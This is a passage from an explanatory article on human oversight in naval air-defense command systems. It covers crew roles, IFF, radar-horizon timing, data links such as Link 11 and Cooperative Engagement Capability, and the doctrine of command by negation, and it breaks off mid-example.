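# Human oversight and distributed decision-making in naval command systems, from Network Centric Warfare to AI-enabled combat management

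## How a warship's crew decides to fire

Naval command systems are the people, computers and radio networks that warships use to find aircraft, missiles and other ships, identify them, and decide whether to shoot. In the Second World War, crews did this with radar sets, voice reports and hand-drawn plots. Software now does much of the work, and ships that sail together share the work, so one ship may fire at a target that only another ship's radar has found. A person is still responsible for every shot, but how much that person decides is harder to say because it changes from one step of an engagement to the next.

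Navies turned to computers as attacks became faster. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, traces this shift first to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, when Japanese pilots flew their aircraft into American ships, and then to the threat of atomic attack by bombers. From the late 1950s the United States ran a continental air defense network called SAGE, whose computers turned reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defenses could reach each one. A track is a computer's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed, height and identity. The US Navy began developing a smaller version of SAGE for ships, the Naval Tactical Data System, in 1956. By then jets had reduced the time crews had to plot a raid by hand, and anti-ship missiles soon reduced it further.

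### The people and their consoles

A warship's crew follows the tactical picture and fights the ship from the combat information center, a dim compartment full of screens. On an American ship, 10 to 20 sailors stand watch there at any moment, according to *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that the room looks calm to a visitor. Everyone wears a headset, typically with a different voice circuit in each ear.

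The commanding officer, or captain, is responsible for the ship and its weapons but has to sleep, and so delegates to a tactical action officer. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* describes this officer as the captain's representative for using the weapons and defending the ship. Captains designate tactical action officers in writing and usually give them authority to release weapons, so the decision to fire at night may well be theirs.

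The watchstanders under the tactical action officer divide the work by subject. An anti-air warfare coordinator runs air defense, assessing reports about air tracks and advising on which to engage. The photograph *USS Mahan (DDG 72) Sailors Stand Combat Information Center Watch* (Husted, 2025) shows a chief warrant officer in that role. An identification operator determines what each track is and enters the identification. A ship's weapons coordinator passes engagement orders to the missile and gun teams, and an electronic warfare supervisor reports any threatening radar signals the ship detects. Titles vary even within one navy. On an American frigate, for example, the weapons coordinator is called a weapons control officer.

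The combat management system is the software and consoles that connect these people to the sensors and weapons. The American Aegis system is the best known. *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system* (Ponsford, 2018), a report for Canada's defense research agency, also reviews Tacticos from Thales in the Netherlands, Saab's 9LV and Lockheed Martin Canada's CMS 330. Ponsford describes such a system as a "cognitive aid" that provides objective recommendations to the commander, who then takes subjective action.

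In practice, people have already shaped what the system recommends. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that crews in the Red Sea have to adjust their radar settings to the sand, temperature and atmosphere at their exact location. Otherwise false echoes fill the screen, and some look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots. Sailors get used to deleting these echoes, and he worried that someone would one day delete a real missile's echo by mistake.

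### One contact, from detection to wreckage

Navies call the steps of an engagement the detect-to-engage sequence, or the kill chain. A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, puts the reader in the role of tactical action officer aboard a cruiser 300 nautical miles off a hostile "Nation Q" at 0200.

**Detection.** An alarm sounds on the electronic support equipment, a set of receivers that detect radar signals from outside the ship. The equipment compares the signal with a stored library and displays a symbol in the direction it came from. The distance is still unknown. The officer tells the captain, and the ship reports the detection to the other ships over a tactical data link, a radio network that carries tracks and orders in a fixed digital format.

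**Tracking.** The long-range radar picks up a faint echo on the same bearing and measures its distance. Within minutes the contact comes into range of a second radar that also measures height. Successive positions give its course and speed, and the echo is sharp enough to suggest a single aircraft.

**Identification.** The receivers match the signal to a type of Nation Q attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. In this scenario, the crew doesn't have to consider whether it might be an airliner.

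**Threat evaluation** means judging which tracks are dangerous and ranking them by urgency. Here the officer has only one track to judge, and the only clue is that the aircraft's radar stops sweeping and locks on to one target, as it would just before a launch. The officer compares this with the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when force is allowed, and concludes that the aircraft has hostile intent. The anti-air warfare commander, who runs air defense for the whole group, then raises the warning from yellow (hostilities probable) to red (attack in progress).

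In **weapon assignment**, someone must choose which weapon, on which ship, will engage which threat and when. In this case, the officer picks one of the cruiser's surface-to-air missiles. The computer calculates where the missile and the aircraft would meet and finds that the point is within the missile's range.

The officer authorizes "batteries release", the permission to fire. The missile leaves at more than twice the speed of sound. The ship tracks both the missile and its target, and sends the missile steering commands.

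During assessment, the radar follows the target down into the sea, and the target's signals stop. If the aircraft had kept coming, the crew would have gone back to choosing a weapon.

The officer made three decisions: to classify the aircraft as hostile, to use a particular weapon, and to fire. Nearly everything the officer knew when making them came from a display.

Since October 2023, American crews have faced much more confusing skies in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen has launched missiles and drones at shipping. In an example the former destroyer captain gave Ziezulewicz, an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying towards the carrier at 340 knots, is probably a returning F/A-18 fighter. But if a drone appears at the same bearing and range, a little lower, the watchstanders or the radar can "swap tracks", giving each object the other's identity. Crews train to select the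 track, look at it, verify it and challenge it again. The captain thought this was hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with fifteen aircraft as well as missiles and drones.

### Asking an aircraft who it is

A radar echo shows where an aircraft is but not whose side it is on. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps determine this by sending a radio challenge, which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, explains that the ship transmits on 1,030 MHz and the transponder replies on 1,090 MHz. The challenge has several modes, and each is used to get different information.

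| Mode | What the reply carries |
|---|---|
| 1 | A two-digit code for general identification or mission |
| 2 | A four-digit code for the individual aircraft or ship |
| 3/A | A four-digit air traffic control code, common to military and civil aircraft |
| C | Altitude, in steps of 100 feet |
| 4 | An encrypted reply that verifies a friend |
| 5 | The encrypted military successor to Mode 4 |

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence of what it is. *Identification Equipment* tells operators to classify an aircraft that does not answer as "unknown" or "hostile", while the air-warfare sheet in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* warns that it may be neutral, hostile, or a friend with a broken transponder. The warning better describes what a crew knows at that point, because an airliner has no Mode 4 or 5 equipment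 and will never answer those challenges.

A civil code does not prove that an aircraft is civilian either, since military aircraft can transmit one. Operators can also match a reply to the wrong aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts how, in 1988, an operator aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes attributed a military reply, apparently from an aircraft on the ground, to an airliner that had just taken off.

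Mode 5 adds a last check. Just before firing, a ship can send a "lethal interrogation", which draws an answer even from a friendly transponder that its crew has left on standby. In a joint exercise off the US East Coast in June 2013, the Aegis system could not come online at first because the published start-up procedure for its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. The testers also found that Aegis needed to make better use of the lethal interrogation. The Navy corrected the manuals, and NAVAIR's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* later reported that the 10,000th Mode 5 transponder had come off the production line. More transponders mean that fewer friendly units will fail to answer, but they don't help a crew tell an airliner from a bomber.

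### How much time there is

A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon for most of its flight, where a ship's radar cannot detect it. The distance to the horizon from a height h is roughly √(2Rh), with R the radius of the Earth. Radio waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth as a third larger than it is, a convention found in the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997). The radar and the missile each have their own horizon, and the two distances add up:

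d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is in kilometers and the heights are in meters. A radar 20 m above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 m when it is about 28 km away. If the missile flies straight at the ship, it takes 92 seconds to arrive at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, or 31 seconds at 900 m/s.

The crew has less time than that, because its own missile also takes time to reach the attacker. Suppose the crew wants to hit the attacker 10 km from the ship, with a missile that averages 680 m/s, about twice the speed of sound.

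| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to the 10 km point | 59 s | 20 s |
| Interceptor's flight to that point | 15 s | 15 s |
| Left for every step before launch | 44 s | 5 s |

A practiced team can report, check and approve in 44 seconds if nothing else is going on, but five seconds is barely enough to read a screen aloud. The ship could accept an intercept at 5 km, which would extend the five seconds to about 18 but leave little time for a second try. The crew has this much time only if the radar detects the missile the instant it clears the horizon.

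Doubling the radar's height to 40 m adds only about 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and eight or nine against the faster one. A report from an aircraft or another ship farther out can give far more. The radar horizon is also farther for a higher target. For that 340-knot track at 10,000 feet, the formula gives a horizon of nearly 250 km, or about 23 minutes of flight, so when a crew has to rush a decision about such an aircraft, the cause is usually something other than a lack of flight time.

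Real engagements can come down to the last seconds. In January 2024, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). A missile flying at 300 m/s would cover that distance in about six seconds.

### In the loop, on the loop

Some ships can fire without waiting for a person's approval. A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves that engagement, while a system with a human on the loop fires unless a supervisor stops it. According to Work, American on-the-loop air defenses date to the 1980s, when the Army introduced Patriot and the Navy introduced Aegis. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, and both can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft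 are in the same airspace.

Both labels usually describe the moment of firing, but much of an engagement happens before then. The tactical action officer off Nation Q was in the loop by any definition. Yet the equipment had matched the radar signal to an aircraft type without anyone approving the match, and the officer relied on that match to judge hostile intent.

Human oversight of an engagement means having the authority, information and time to change the outcome. A person in the loop who lacks any one of these may still press the button but provides little oversight. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s. Its captain had the authority to hold fire, but the watchstanders on duty did not know that their IFF was failing, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators also faulted crew members up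 and down the chain of command for missing red flags or not voicing concerns, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. A junior sailor who doubts an aircraft's identification may have the information needed to prevent a mistake, but be able to act on it only by speaking up.

Crews can also gain time to think by making some firing decisions in advance. A captain can spend an afternoon deciding which kinds of track the system may engage automatically and entering those rules as doctrine statements. The captain then has hours to think instead of five seconds, but knows nothing about the particular aircraft or missile that will later fit the rules.

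## Data links and the shared air picture

A radar on another ship or aircraft can give a crew minutes of warning instead of seconds, provided its tracks appear on the crew's screens in time and in the right place. The naval historian Norman Friedman considers this central to modern naval fighting and argues that network-centric warfare is really "picture-centric" warfare, in which commanders fight from a more or less live picture of events. Dombrowski (2010), in *Network-centric Warfare*, a review of Friedman's book of the same name, objects that the picture is only one dimension of the theory. Friedman's term fits air defense at sea well, because crews decide whether to fire by looking at an air picture, the set of tracks and identities that a force believes describes the airspace around it.

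### The first shared pictures

According to IEEE-USA InSight, a naval radar could show some 300 aircraft by the end of the Second World War, but the sailors plotting them by hand could keep up with only a small fraction. Three navies set out to mechanize the plotting.

Britain's Comprehensive Display System went to sea in the carrier HMS Victorious in 1958. Operators marked each radar echo with a joystick, and the system stored it as a numbered track that fighter controllers could see on their own displays. The Naval Review's *The Information Age and Naval Command & Control* recounts that in Exercise Riptide the next year, the carrier's fighters coped with such dense raids that the US Navy thought the ship must have more fighters than it did, or have fitted them with radar.

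After escorting Atlantic convoys in the Second World War, Canada's navy wanted every escort to see what the others saw. In 1953 it put a digital computer on each of two minesweepers and linked them by radio, while a shore station simulated submarines. Each computer corrected for the ships' motion and displayed the shared contacts as seen from its own ship. The system, called DATAR, worked, although engineers had to keep replacing failed vacuum tubes. Canada could not afford to develop it alone and the United States declined to buy it, but IEEE-USA InSight credits DATAR with informing the American design.

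That design was the Naval Tactical Data System, which entered service in 1962. Irvin McNally, a radar officer, originated it. The computers of SAGE, the continental air defense network, were so big that only a special command ship could have carried one. According to Boslaugh in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, McNally reasoned that an enemy would attack that ship first and that losing it would blind the whole force. He proposed smaller transistor computers for every ship from guided missile frigates upwards. They would divide the tracking among themselves over an automatic radio link, number the tracks, and show every crew the whole force's picture. Each computer also had to keep track of its own ship's position, because moving ships can't combine their target positions correctly without knowing where they are relative to each other.

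McNally and his colleague Edward Svendsen meant the system to take over repetitive work. It would rank the attackers and recommend a weapon, but leave the firing key to a person. Some captains were not reassured and came to the project office to say they would take their new ships to sea with the system switched off, according to ETHW's *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*.

The two officers had planned to use ultra-high-frequency (UHF) radio, which reaches roughly to the horizon, because a task force was usually less than 20 miles across. But the Navy now planned to spread its ships over as much as 150 miles so that one hydrogen bomb could not destroy them all, and it wanted a link that reached 300 miles. The link therefore had to use high-frequency (HF) radio, which can follow the curve of the sea.

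The allies still had to agree on a message format. In 1958 Lord Mountbatten, a British admiral who had specialized in signals, came to San Diego to watch a test of the American format. A shore station sent a message to a research ship, which sent it back with the ones and zeros swapped. The computer added the two versions, so a perfect exchange printed as all ones. Mountbatten saw far too many zeros and blamed the format. That night, according to Boslaugh's *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System*, three American officers found that the excess errors fell in two of the 30 positions in each data word, which pointed to two badly tuned components on the ship. Britain and Canada eventually adopted the American format, which became Link 11. ETHW's *Legacy of NTDS* reports that by December 1966 the American, British, Canadian, French, Italian and German navies could share tracks over it.

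### Which ship reports a track

A Link 11 track report gives an aircraft's position, heading, speed, altitude and identity. If every ship that detected an aircraft reported it, the network would fill with duplicate reports, so the rules make one ship responsible for reporting each track. Lee, Lundy and Krill's *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (2002) gives the fullest account of how this worked and how it went wrong. All three worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which developed many of the remedies for the US Navy, so the measurements they report are largely the developer's own.

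Each ship rated its track of a target on a seven-level scale called track quality. The rating depended on how often the radar updated the track and which ship had found the target first. It did not include the radar's accuracy, but this omission mattered little while every ship had a similar rotating antenna.

Suppose a destroyer detects a bomber and reports it at level 7. A minute later an Aegis cruiser detects the same bomber. The cruiser's SPY-1A radar is more accurate and updates faster, but the scale stops at 7, so the cruiser cannot report a higher rating. Under the rule, the destroyer keeps responsibility for reporting the track until its rating falls by two levels and another ship's is two levels higher, or until it drops the track. As long as the destroyer's radar detects the bomber on each sweep, the rest of the force receives the destroyer's poorer track.

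The first Aegis cruiser encountered this problem as soon as it joined the fleet in 1983. The rule excluded the ship unless it was the first to find a target, which often depended on where it was sailing.

The laboratory's remedy, "Dial-A-TQ", lets a force cap the rating each ship may claim. If the cruiser may use level 7 and every other ship is capped at 5, the cruiser's rating is always two levels higher, so the cruiser takes over the track. This also means someone decides, before any aircraft appears, which ship's radar the force will rely on.

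The link also carries identities, each as one of six labels: friend, unknown assumed friend, unknown pending, unknown evaluated, unknown assumed enemy, and hostile. A crew that receives the label "unknown assumed enemy" learns another ship's conclusion but may not learn the reasons for it.

### One aircraft, two tracks

In the 1980s, ships and aircraft could fix their positions only to within a few miles, and their radars were often misaligned with true north. Either error can make one aircraft appear as two in the shared air picture.

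In this example, two ships are 20 nautical miles apart, and positions are in miles east and north of ship A. Ship B's navigation is wrong by two miles.

| | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| True position of the ship | 0 east, 0 north | 20 east, 0 north |
| Position the ship reports | 0 east, 0 north | 20 east, 2 north |
| Aircraft's position relative to the ship, by radar | 20 east, 40 north | 0 east, 40 north |
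| Aircraft's position, as reported | 20 east, 40 north | 20 east, 42 north |

Both radars have measured the aircraft's position perfectly, yet the link now carries two tracks for it, two miles apart, and the crew of a third ship might well mistake them for two aircraft in formation.

A radar that is out of line with north adds a sideways error that grows with distance. If ship B's radar is also off by two degrees, it shifts this aircraft by another 1.4 miles, and would shift one at 100 miles by 3.5. For small angles, the total error in a report is roughly

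error ≈ e + θr

where e is the navigation error, θ is the misalignment in radians and r is the distance from the radar to the aircraft. The two parts add as arrows, with θr pointing at right angles to the line of sight.

Correcting these errors so that ships share one set of coordinates is called gridlock. One ship or aircraft serves as the reference, and the others align to it. Each of the others has three unknowns to find, the east and north components of e and the angle θ. Every aircraft that it and the reference both track gives two equations, one for the east-west difference between the two reported positions and one for the north-south difference. Two such aircraft are therefore enough in principle, and additional ones help average out the radars' measurement errors.

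To align its tracks with the reference unit's, a ship must first identify which tracks the two have in common, but it can't do that until the tracks are aligned. The laboratory's Shipboard Gridlock System solves this problem in two stages. It first compares the two whole patterns of tracks to find the shift and rotation that roughly align them. This identifies enough common aircraft to start the second stage, a Kalman filter, which refines an estimate with each new measurement according to how reliable that measurement is. The coarse comparison keeps running in the background in case the filter drifts away from a valid answer.

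Once the ships are aligned, correlation merges the duplicate tracks of each aircraft into one. Lee and colleagues report that the system made at least 98% of correlations correctly and that fewer than 1% were false. If two ships tracked the same 200 aircraft, a 2% miss rate would leave about four of them showing twice. A false correlation is rarer but more dangerous because it merges two different aircraft, so an airliner and a nearby attacker could both appear under the attacker's symbol.

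Gridlock makes the ships agree with the reference unit, whose own reported position may be wrong. When ships aim missiles at one another's targets, this agreement matters more than true position. But if the whole picture is two miles too far north, an airliner in the middle of its airway may appear outside it on every screen in the force.

Correlation also needs steady tracks to work on. Until 1983, the Navy's main height-finding radar, the AN/SPS-48C, needed operators to start and maintain its tracks. Operators often turned down its sensitivity to keep weather and land echoes from producing false tracks, and exercises showed that some threats then went undetected. A new processor sorted the detections automatically. In a typical crowded environment, it reduced up to 20 million possible detections in each turn of the antenna to about 4,000 radar hits, then 1,200 hits, then 900 contacts and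 finally 140 track updates. Nobody could review those choices at that speed, so the operator sees the 140 updates and has to trust the processor about the rest.

### Gaps in the link

These systems worked well together in laboratory conditions but often badly at sea. The laboratory examined data from 20 battle group operations and found that Link 11 was reliably connected only 61% of the time on average. A ship's own superstructure distorted its HF signals, differently on each frequency, and the upper atmosphere reflected interference from around the world. When these radio problems caused reports to go missing, ships created new tracks for aircraft that already had one, so their screens showed more aircraft than were actually there.

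Engineers responded by sending the same data over three HF radios and one UHF radio at once. Every 13.3 milliseconds, the equipment picked the best copy of each piece of data. Average connectivity rose to 97%, compared with 90% to 93% when one fewer HF radio was used. The 97% is about what simple probability would predict, because if each of four radios got through 61% of the time and they failed independently, all four would fail together about 2% of the time (0.39⁴).

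Four ships of the USS Ranger battle group used this Multi-Frequency Link at sea for more than eight months. When they joined the much larger force for the 1991 Gulf War, the benefit disappeared, because most of the other ships and aircraft had only single-frequency equipment, which reduced the network's performance. A later version ran two networks side by side. It forwarded each older unit's reports through whichever newer ship was receiving that unit best, which often raised the older units' connectivity to 80% or more.

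By then Link 16 was coming into service. It assigns each participant time slots in which to transmit, and it had more capacity than Link 11. Lee and colleagues expected the two links to operate together for many years, so the laboratory's equipment also forwarded tracks between them and ran gridlock and correlation for each.

Both links mainly carry tracks, which are estimates of position and speed that one ship's software has made by smoothing radar measurements. These estimates lag when an aircraft turns. Another crew can use them as a warning or to decide where to look, but guiding a missile to a fast, turning target requires a more accurate estimate.

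### Sharing the measurements themselves

In the Cooperative Engagement Capability, each ship instead sends the others its raw radar measurements of range, bearing and elevation, along with replies to IFF challenges, as *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the same laboratory, explains. Every ship then runs the same calculations on the same data and arrives at the same composite track.

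The calculation gives more weight to the more accurate sensor. In the simplest case, two radars measure the same coordinate as x₁ and x₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, and the best combined estimate is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the two radars have errors of 50 m and 150 m, the better one gets 90% of the weight and the combined error is about 47 m, only slightly less than that of the better radar alone. The larger benefit is that the track can continue when one radar loses the target behind a mountain or in jamming, because another ship's radar may still detect it.

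To move this much data, the first version used a dedicated radio whose antenna steers its beam electronically and points it at one other ship at a time. Atomic clocks keep all the ships on the same schedule, and the network reroutes data automatically when a path fails. An operator on one ship, the net control unit, starts the network from a menu, and nobody has to manage it after that.

The same control unit can enter identification rules that every ship in the network applies. These rules can use an aircraft's speed, its IFF replies, and its position relative to borders and airways. Shared rules prevent the conflicting identifications that arise when crews on different ships enter different rules, but one badly drawn rule can cause every ship to misidentify an aircraft at once.

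False tracks spread as well. A crew may tolerate one false track on its own screen, but if ten ships each contribute one, every crew sees ten. The designers found that a false-track rate acceptable on a single ship was often too high for a network, so they added more filtering.

**Engagement on remote data** is the most far-reaching use of the system. A ship launches a missile and guides it to a target using another ship's radar, even if its own radar never detects the target. In the 1980s, a cruiser or destroyer could already wait far ahead of the carrier with its radars silent and fire at Soviet bombers using Link 11 tracks, usually from an Aegis ship. But it still had to find the bomber with its own fire control radar, which it switched on for the last part of the missile's flight.

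Cooperative Engagement removed the last independent check, the firing ship's own radar view of the target. The Standard Missile-2 homes on radio energy reflected from its target. In the usual form of remote engagement, the firing ship supplies that energy with a narrow beam called an illuminator, which it aims using another ship's data. The target must still be above the firing ship's horizon for the beam to reach it, but jamming or clutter may hide it from that ship's radar.

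Whether such a shot can work depends heavily on where the ships are. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes a planning tool that tests each possible pair of firing ship and data provider at 10,201 points around the firing ship. At each point, it checks whether the provider's radar can hold the target, the firing ship can aim its illuminator accurately enough, enough energy reaches the missile, and the missile's seeker can find the target and distinguish it from clutter. Three ships make six pairs, since each can fire on data from either of the others, and eight ships, the tool's maximum, make 56. Each pair takes about a second, so a commander can test even the largest formation in about a minute. This lets people influence remote engagements hours before they happen, but the tool calculates only whether a missile could hit the target, on the assumption that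 the target is a threat.

The first live engagement using remote data took place near Puerto Rico in June 1994. The cruiser USS Anzio fired at a high-flying drone using radar data from another cruiser, USS Cape St. George. The testers had stopped Anzio from using its own radar reports so that it had to rely on the other ship's. Later tests used sea-skimming drones under heavy jamming, and in almost all cases the missiles passed close enough to destroy the target.

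Grant, who had managed the laboratory's part of the program, reports in *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (2002) that the Navy's operational testers approved the shipboard system without conditions in 2001. In a four-hour stress test that year, 11 participants shared between 800 and 1,000 tracks.

### The Mountain Top tests

Remote data can also guide a missile beyond the firing ship's horizon if elevated radars can both detect and illuminate the target. The Navy tested this on the Hawaiian island of Kauai in January and February 1996. Zinger and Krill's *Mountain Top* explains that the radars were too heavy for an aircraft, so engineers installed them 3,800 feet up a mountain.

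According to the horizon formula, a radar at that height could first detect a missile flying 5 m above the sea from about 149 km away, compared with 28 km for a shipboard radar. If the radar is powerful enough to detect the missile at that distance, the warning time for a missile travelling at 300 m/s increases from 92 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The firing ship was the cruiser USS Lake Erie, and the targets were low-flying drones. Each engagement went through the same steps.

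| Step | Where it happened | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Align the radars, using aircraft that both sites could track | Ship and mountain | Software |
| Detect the drone and send measurements to the ship | Mountain | Search radar and software |
| Order the engagement | Ship | Operator |
| Find the drone with a more precise radar | Mountain | Software, prompted by the order |
| Launch the missile and steer it towards the drone | Ship | Aegis, using the mountain's data |
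| Illuminate the drone so that the missile could home on it | Mountain | Illuminator, on a command from the network |

All three drones were beyond the ship's horizon, and all three missiles succeeded, the first with a direct hit. Zinger and Krill call this the first engagement of a low-altitude target beyond the firing ship's horizon.

In the third test, the operator ordered the engagement, but the precise radar on the mountain could not find the drone because reflections from the sea were canceling out its signal at that distance. The network reported to the ship that the data was unavailable. The operator gave the order again, and by then the drone had flown out of that area. The operator could respond sensibly because the system had reported that data was missing. If the mountain radar had sent a wrong track that was presented as reliable, the ship's own radar would have shown nothing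 to contradict it.

Later trials added two more cruisers, and ships using remote data made five successful firings against higher-flying drones. In one trial, Anzio and Cape St. George each hit a drone at almost the same moment using Lake Erie's radar. In another exercise, cruisers, an aircraft and the mountain site tracked 12 fighters through heavy jamming without losing the identity of any of them.

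These are impressive results for tracking and guidance. They provide much less evidence about judgment, because the targets were drones that the testers had launched and no crew had to consider whether its target might be an airliner.

### Checking a track from another ship

Precise tracking does not identify an aircraft. Grant pointed out that Cooperative Engagement distributed only radar and IFF data, so crews still had to infer that many aircraft were threats from their suspicious flying and the fact that they were not known to be friendly. Failure to answer an IFF challenge is weak evidence, and sharing it among ships does not strengthen it. However, a steady, accurate track may make the identification look better founded than it is.

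Sharing tracks can also make a second crew's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose two crews, each using its own radar and judgment, would independently misidentify a certain kind of contact one time in 20. Both would get the same contact wrong only one time in 400. If they are looking at the same composite track with an identity from the same rule, they may both be wrong one time in 20, and the second crew's agreement adds almost nothing. A captain who hears another ship confirm a hostile track therefore needs to know whether that ship's crew checked the contact independently.

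The system's display can show which sensors are contributing to a track, the track's history and the identification rules in force, and operators can call it up at most consoles. A crew with several minutes can use it to discover that a track depends on one distant radar, then ask that ship by voice what it sees. Few crews would manage this in the 44 seconds that a subsonic sea-skimming missile might leave them. They also might not think to try, because the designers made remote engagement, in the words of *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, "essentially transparent to the combat system operators." This reduces the crew's workload, but it also means that a shot based on another ship's radar may feel much like any other.

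Staying outside the network does not make a ship safer. Grant cites simulations in which air defense sensors outside the network made the joint picture less clear and consistent. He also warns that adding poorer sensors could corrupt the composite tracks unless new software prevented it. Real shootings have involved problems with shared tracks: confusion over a track number aboard USS Vincennes in 1988 and failing links aboard USS Gettysburg in 2024.

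In an engagement on remote data, the captain of the firing ship still has the authority to hold fire. To use that authority well, the captain may need information from an operator 30 miles away, whose radar is the only one tracking the target and who might not be consulted.

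## Delegated command within a naval force

A data link can show ten ships the same hostile track, but it does not determine which of them should shoot. If they all fire, the force wastes missiles it may need later, and if each captain assumes that another ship will engage the target, nobody fires. The force therefore needs one officer with authority over its air defense. In American and allied forces, this is usually a subordinate of the force commander. The subordinate acts first and then reports to the force commander, who can overrule the decision.

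### Who may order what

The officer in tactical command, or force commander, is usually the senior officer present. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018) and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Maritime Operations* (2025), this officer can divide authority by type of threat, an arrangement called composite warfare. The main posts are much the same in both publications.

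| Post | Responsibility | May start an action without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Composite warfare commander | Defending the whole force | Yes, unless the force commander objects |
| Warfare commanders | One each for air defense, surface ships, submarines, strikes and information warfare | Yes, within limits the force commander sets |
| Functional group commanders (US) | Narrower jobs, often temporary, such as ballistic missile defense | Only with specific authorization |
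| Coordinators | Shared resources such as helicopters, airspace and the force's tracks | No |

An air defense commander with this authority can order a destroyer to shoot down an attacking aircraft without first calling the flagship. The coordinator who manages the helicopters can't decide to send one after a submarine, because the antisubmarine commander makes that choice.

One ship may answer to several commanders at once. The air defense commander may control its missiles while the antisubmarine commander controls its sonar, but only one commander can order the ship to move. An air defense commander who wants a cruiser ten miles closer to the threat has to ask whoever controls its movements, and the force commander or composite warfare commander settles any disagreement. These disagreements can be serious because a ship's position largely determines what it can shoot at.

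Navies delegate defense more freely than attack. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the force commander keeps close control of power projection, which includes strikes on land. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article written for the Australian Army's journal, explains that an incoming missile forces a decision within seconds, while an attack can usually wait. The article adds that a captain never delegates the firing of strike weapons to a warfare officer. A higher headquarters plans and approves Tomahawk cruise missile missions, and the ship can refuse only for its own safety.

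### Why navies delegated

Captains had to delegate before admirals did. Before radar, a captain could follow a battle from the bridge, eat there, and sleep in a cabin nearby. Radar and sonar then produced more information than anyone could combine on a bridge, so navies built combat information centers. Captains began leaving decisions about weapons to the warfare officers there, and stepped in only to change or stop a decision.

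In the 1970s, Soviet bombers, submarines and surface ships could all fire missiles at a carrier from different directions, and the admiral commanding the carrier group could not follow three battles at once. *Employing the US Navy's Composite Warfare Commander Construct* (Ziegenfuss, 2021) dates composite warfare to that decade and traces its philosophy to Admiral Ernest King. *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2024) recounts that in January 1941 King criticized the Navy's habit of telling subordinates how to do things as well as what to do. He argued that commanders would have no time for such details in a war against the Axis powers.

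### Command by negation, step by step

Under command by negation, a subordinate acts on their own initiative and reports, and the superior intervenes only to forbid. NATO calls it command by veto. It works like this:

1. Before the operation, the force commander and staff assess the likely threats and plan a response to each.
2. The force commander delegates a task, such as air defense, and sets its limits.
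3. When a threat appears, the subordinate starts the planned response at once and reports it.
4. The force commander follows the reports. Silence means approval.
5. To stop or change the action, the force commander says so, and the subordinate complies.

The force commander remains accountable for the result either way.

The limits in step 2 can be quite detailed. On an Australian warship, a warfare officer might be allowed to answer a radio challenge from a foreign warship and tell the captain immediately afterwards, but need permission to launch a helicopter. The limits can change with the threat level, the distance to the enemy, and whether the captain is in the room. Regardless of these limits, the officer may always use force in self-defense and inform the captain later.

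Command by negation falls between direct orders and mission command, which originated in the Prussian army. In mission command, the superior explains the purpose of an operation and the required result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

| | Direct orders | Command by negation | Mission command |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the superior provides | Explicit instructions | Planned responses and limits | The purpose, the result required and limits |
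| Who starts the action | The superior | The subordinate | The subordinate |
| The superior's part during it | Directs each step | Listens, and can forbid | May not hear of it until later |
| What the superior's silence means | Wait | Carry on | Nothing in particular |
| Where it works best | Airspace control, maneuvering in formation | Fast defense against expected threats | Changing situations, poor communications |

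Captain John Collins practiced mission command, though nobody called it that at the time, when he took the cruiser HMAS Sydney into the Battle of Cape Spada in 1940. He told neither his headquarters nor the British destroyers already in contact with the Italians where he was or what he intended. His superiors had anticipated in his orders that he might be able to help, and they expected him to do so without asking.

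According to NATO, commanders in practice use a mixture of methods. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) similarly moved away from mission command as the single model and towards "command on a spectrum". Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, object that mission command begins with a bias towards decentralizing and gives officers no tools for working out where control should lie. The objection is fair at sea, because the person with the best information and the person with enough time to use it may be on different ships. In ballistic missile defense, a headquarters ashore may have an excellent picture of the threat, but its communications are too slow to run the engagement, so it alerts the ship, which then fires.

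### Eight seconds to object

The value of a veto depends on when the subordinate announces the action. Suppose an unidentified aircraft is flying towards a carrier at 200 m/s, ignoring IFF challenges and radio warnings. The plan allows the air defense commander to engage such an aircraft and calls for hitting it at least 40 km from the carrier. A destroyer beside the carrier has a missile that averages 800 m/s.

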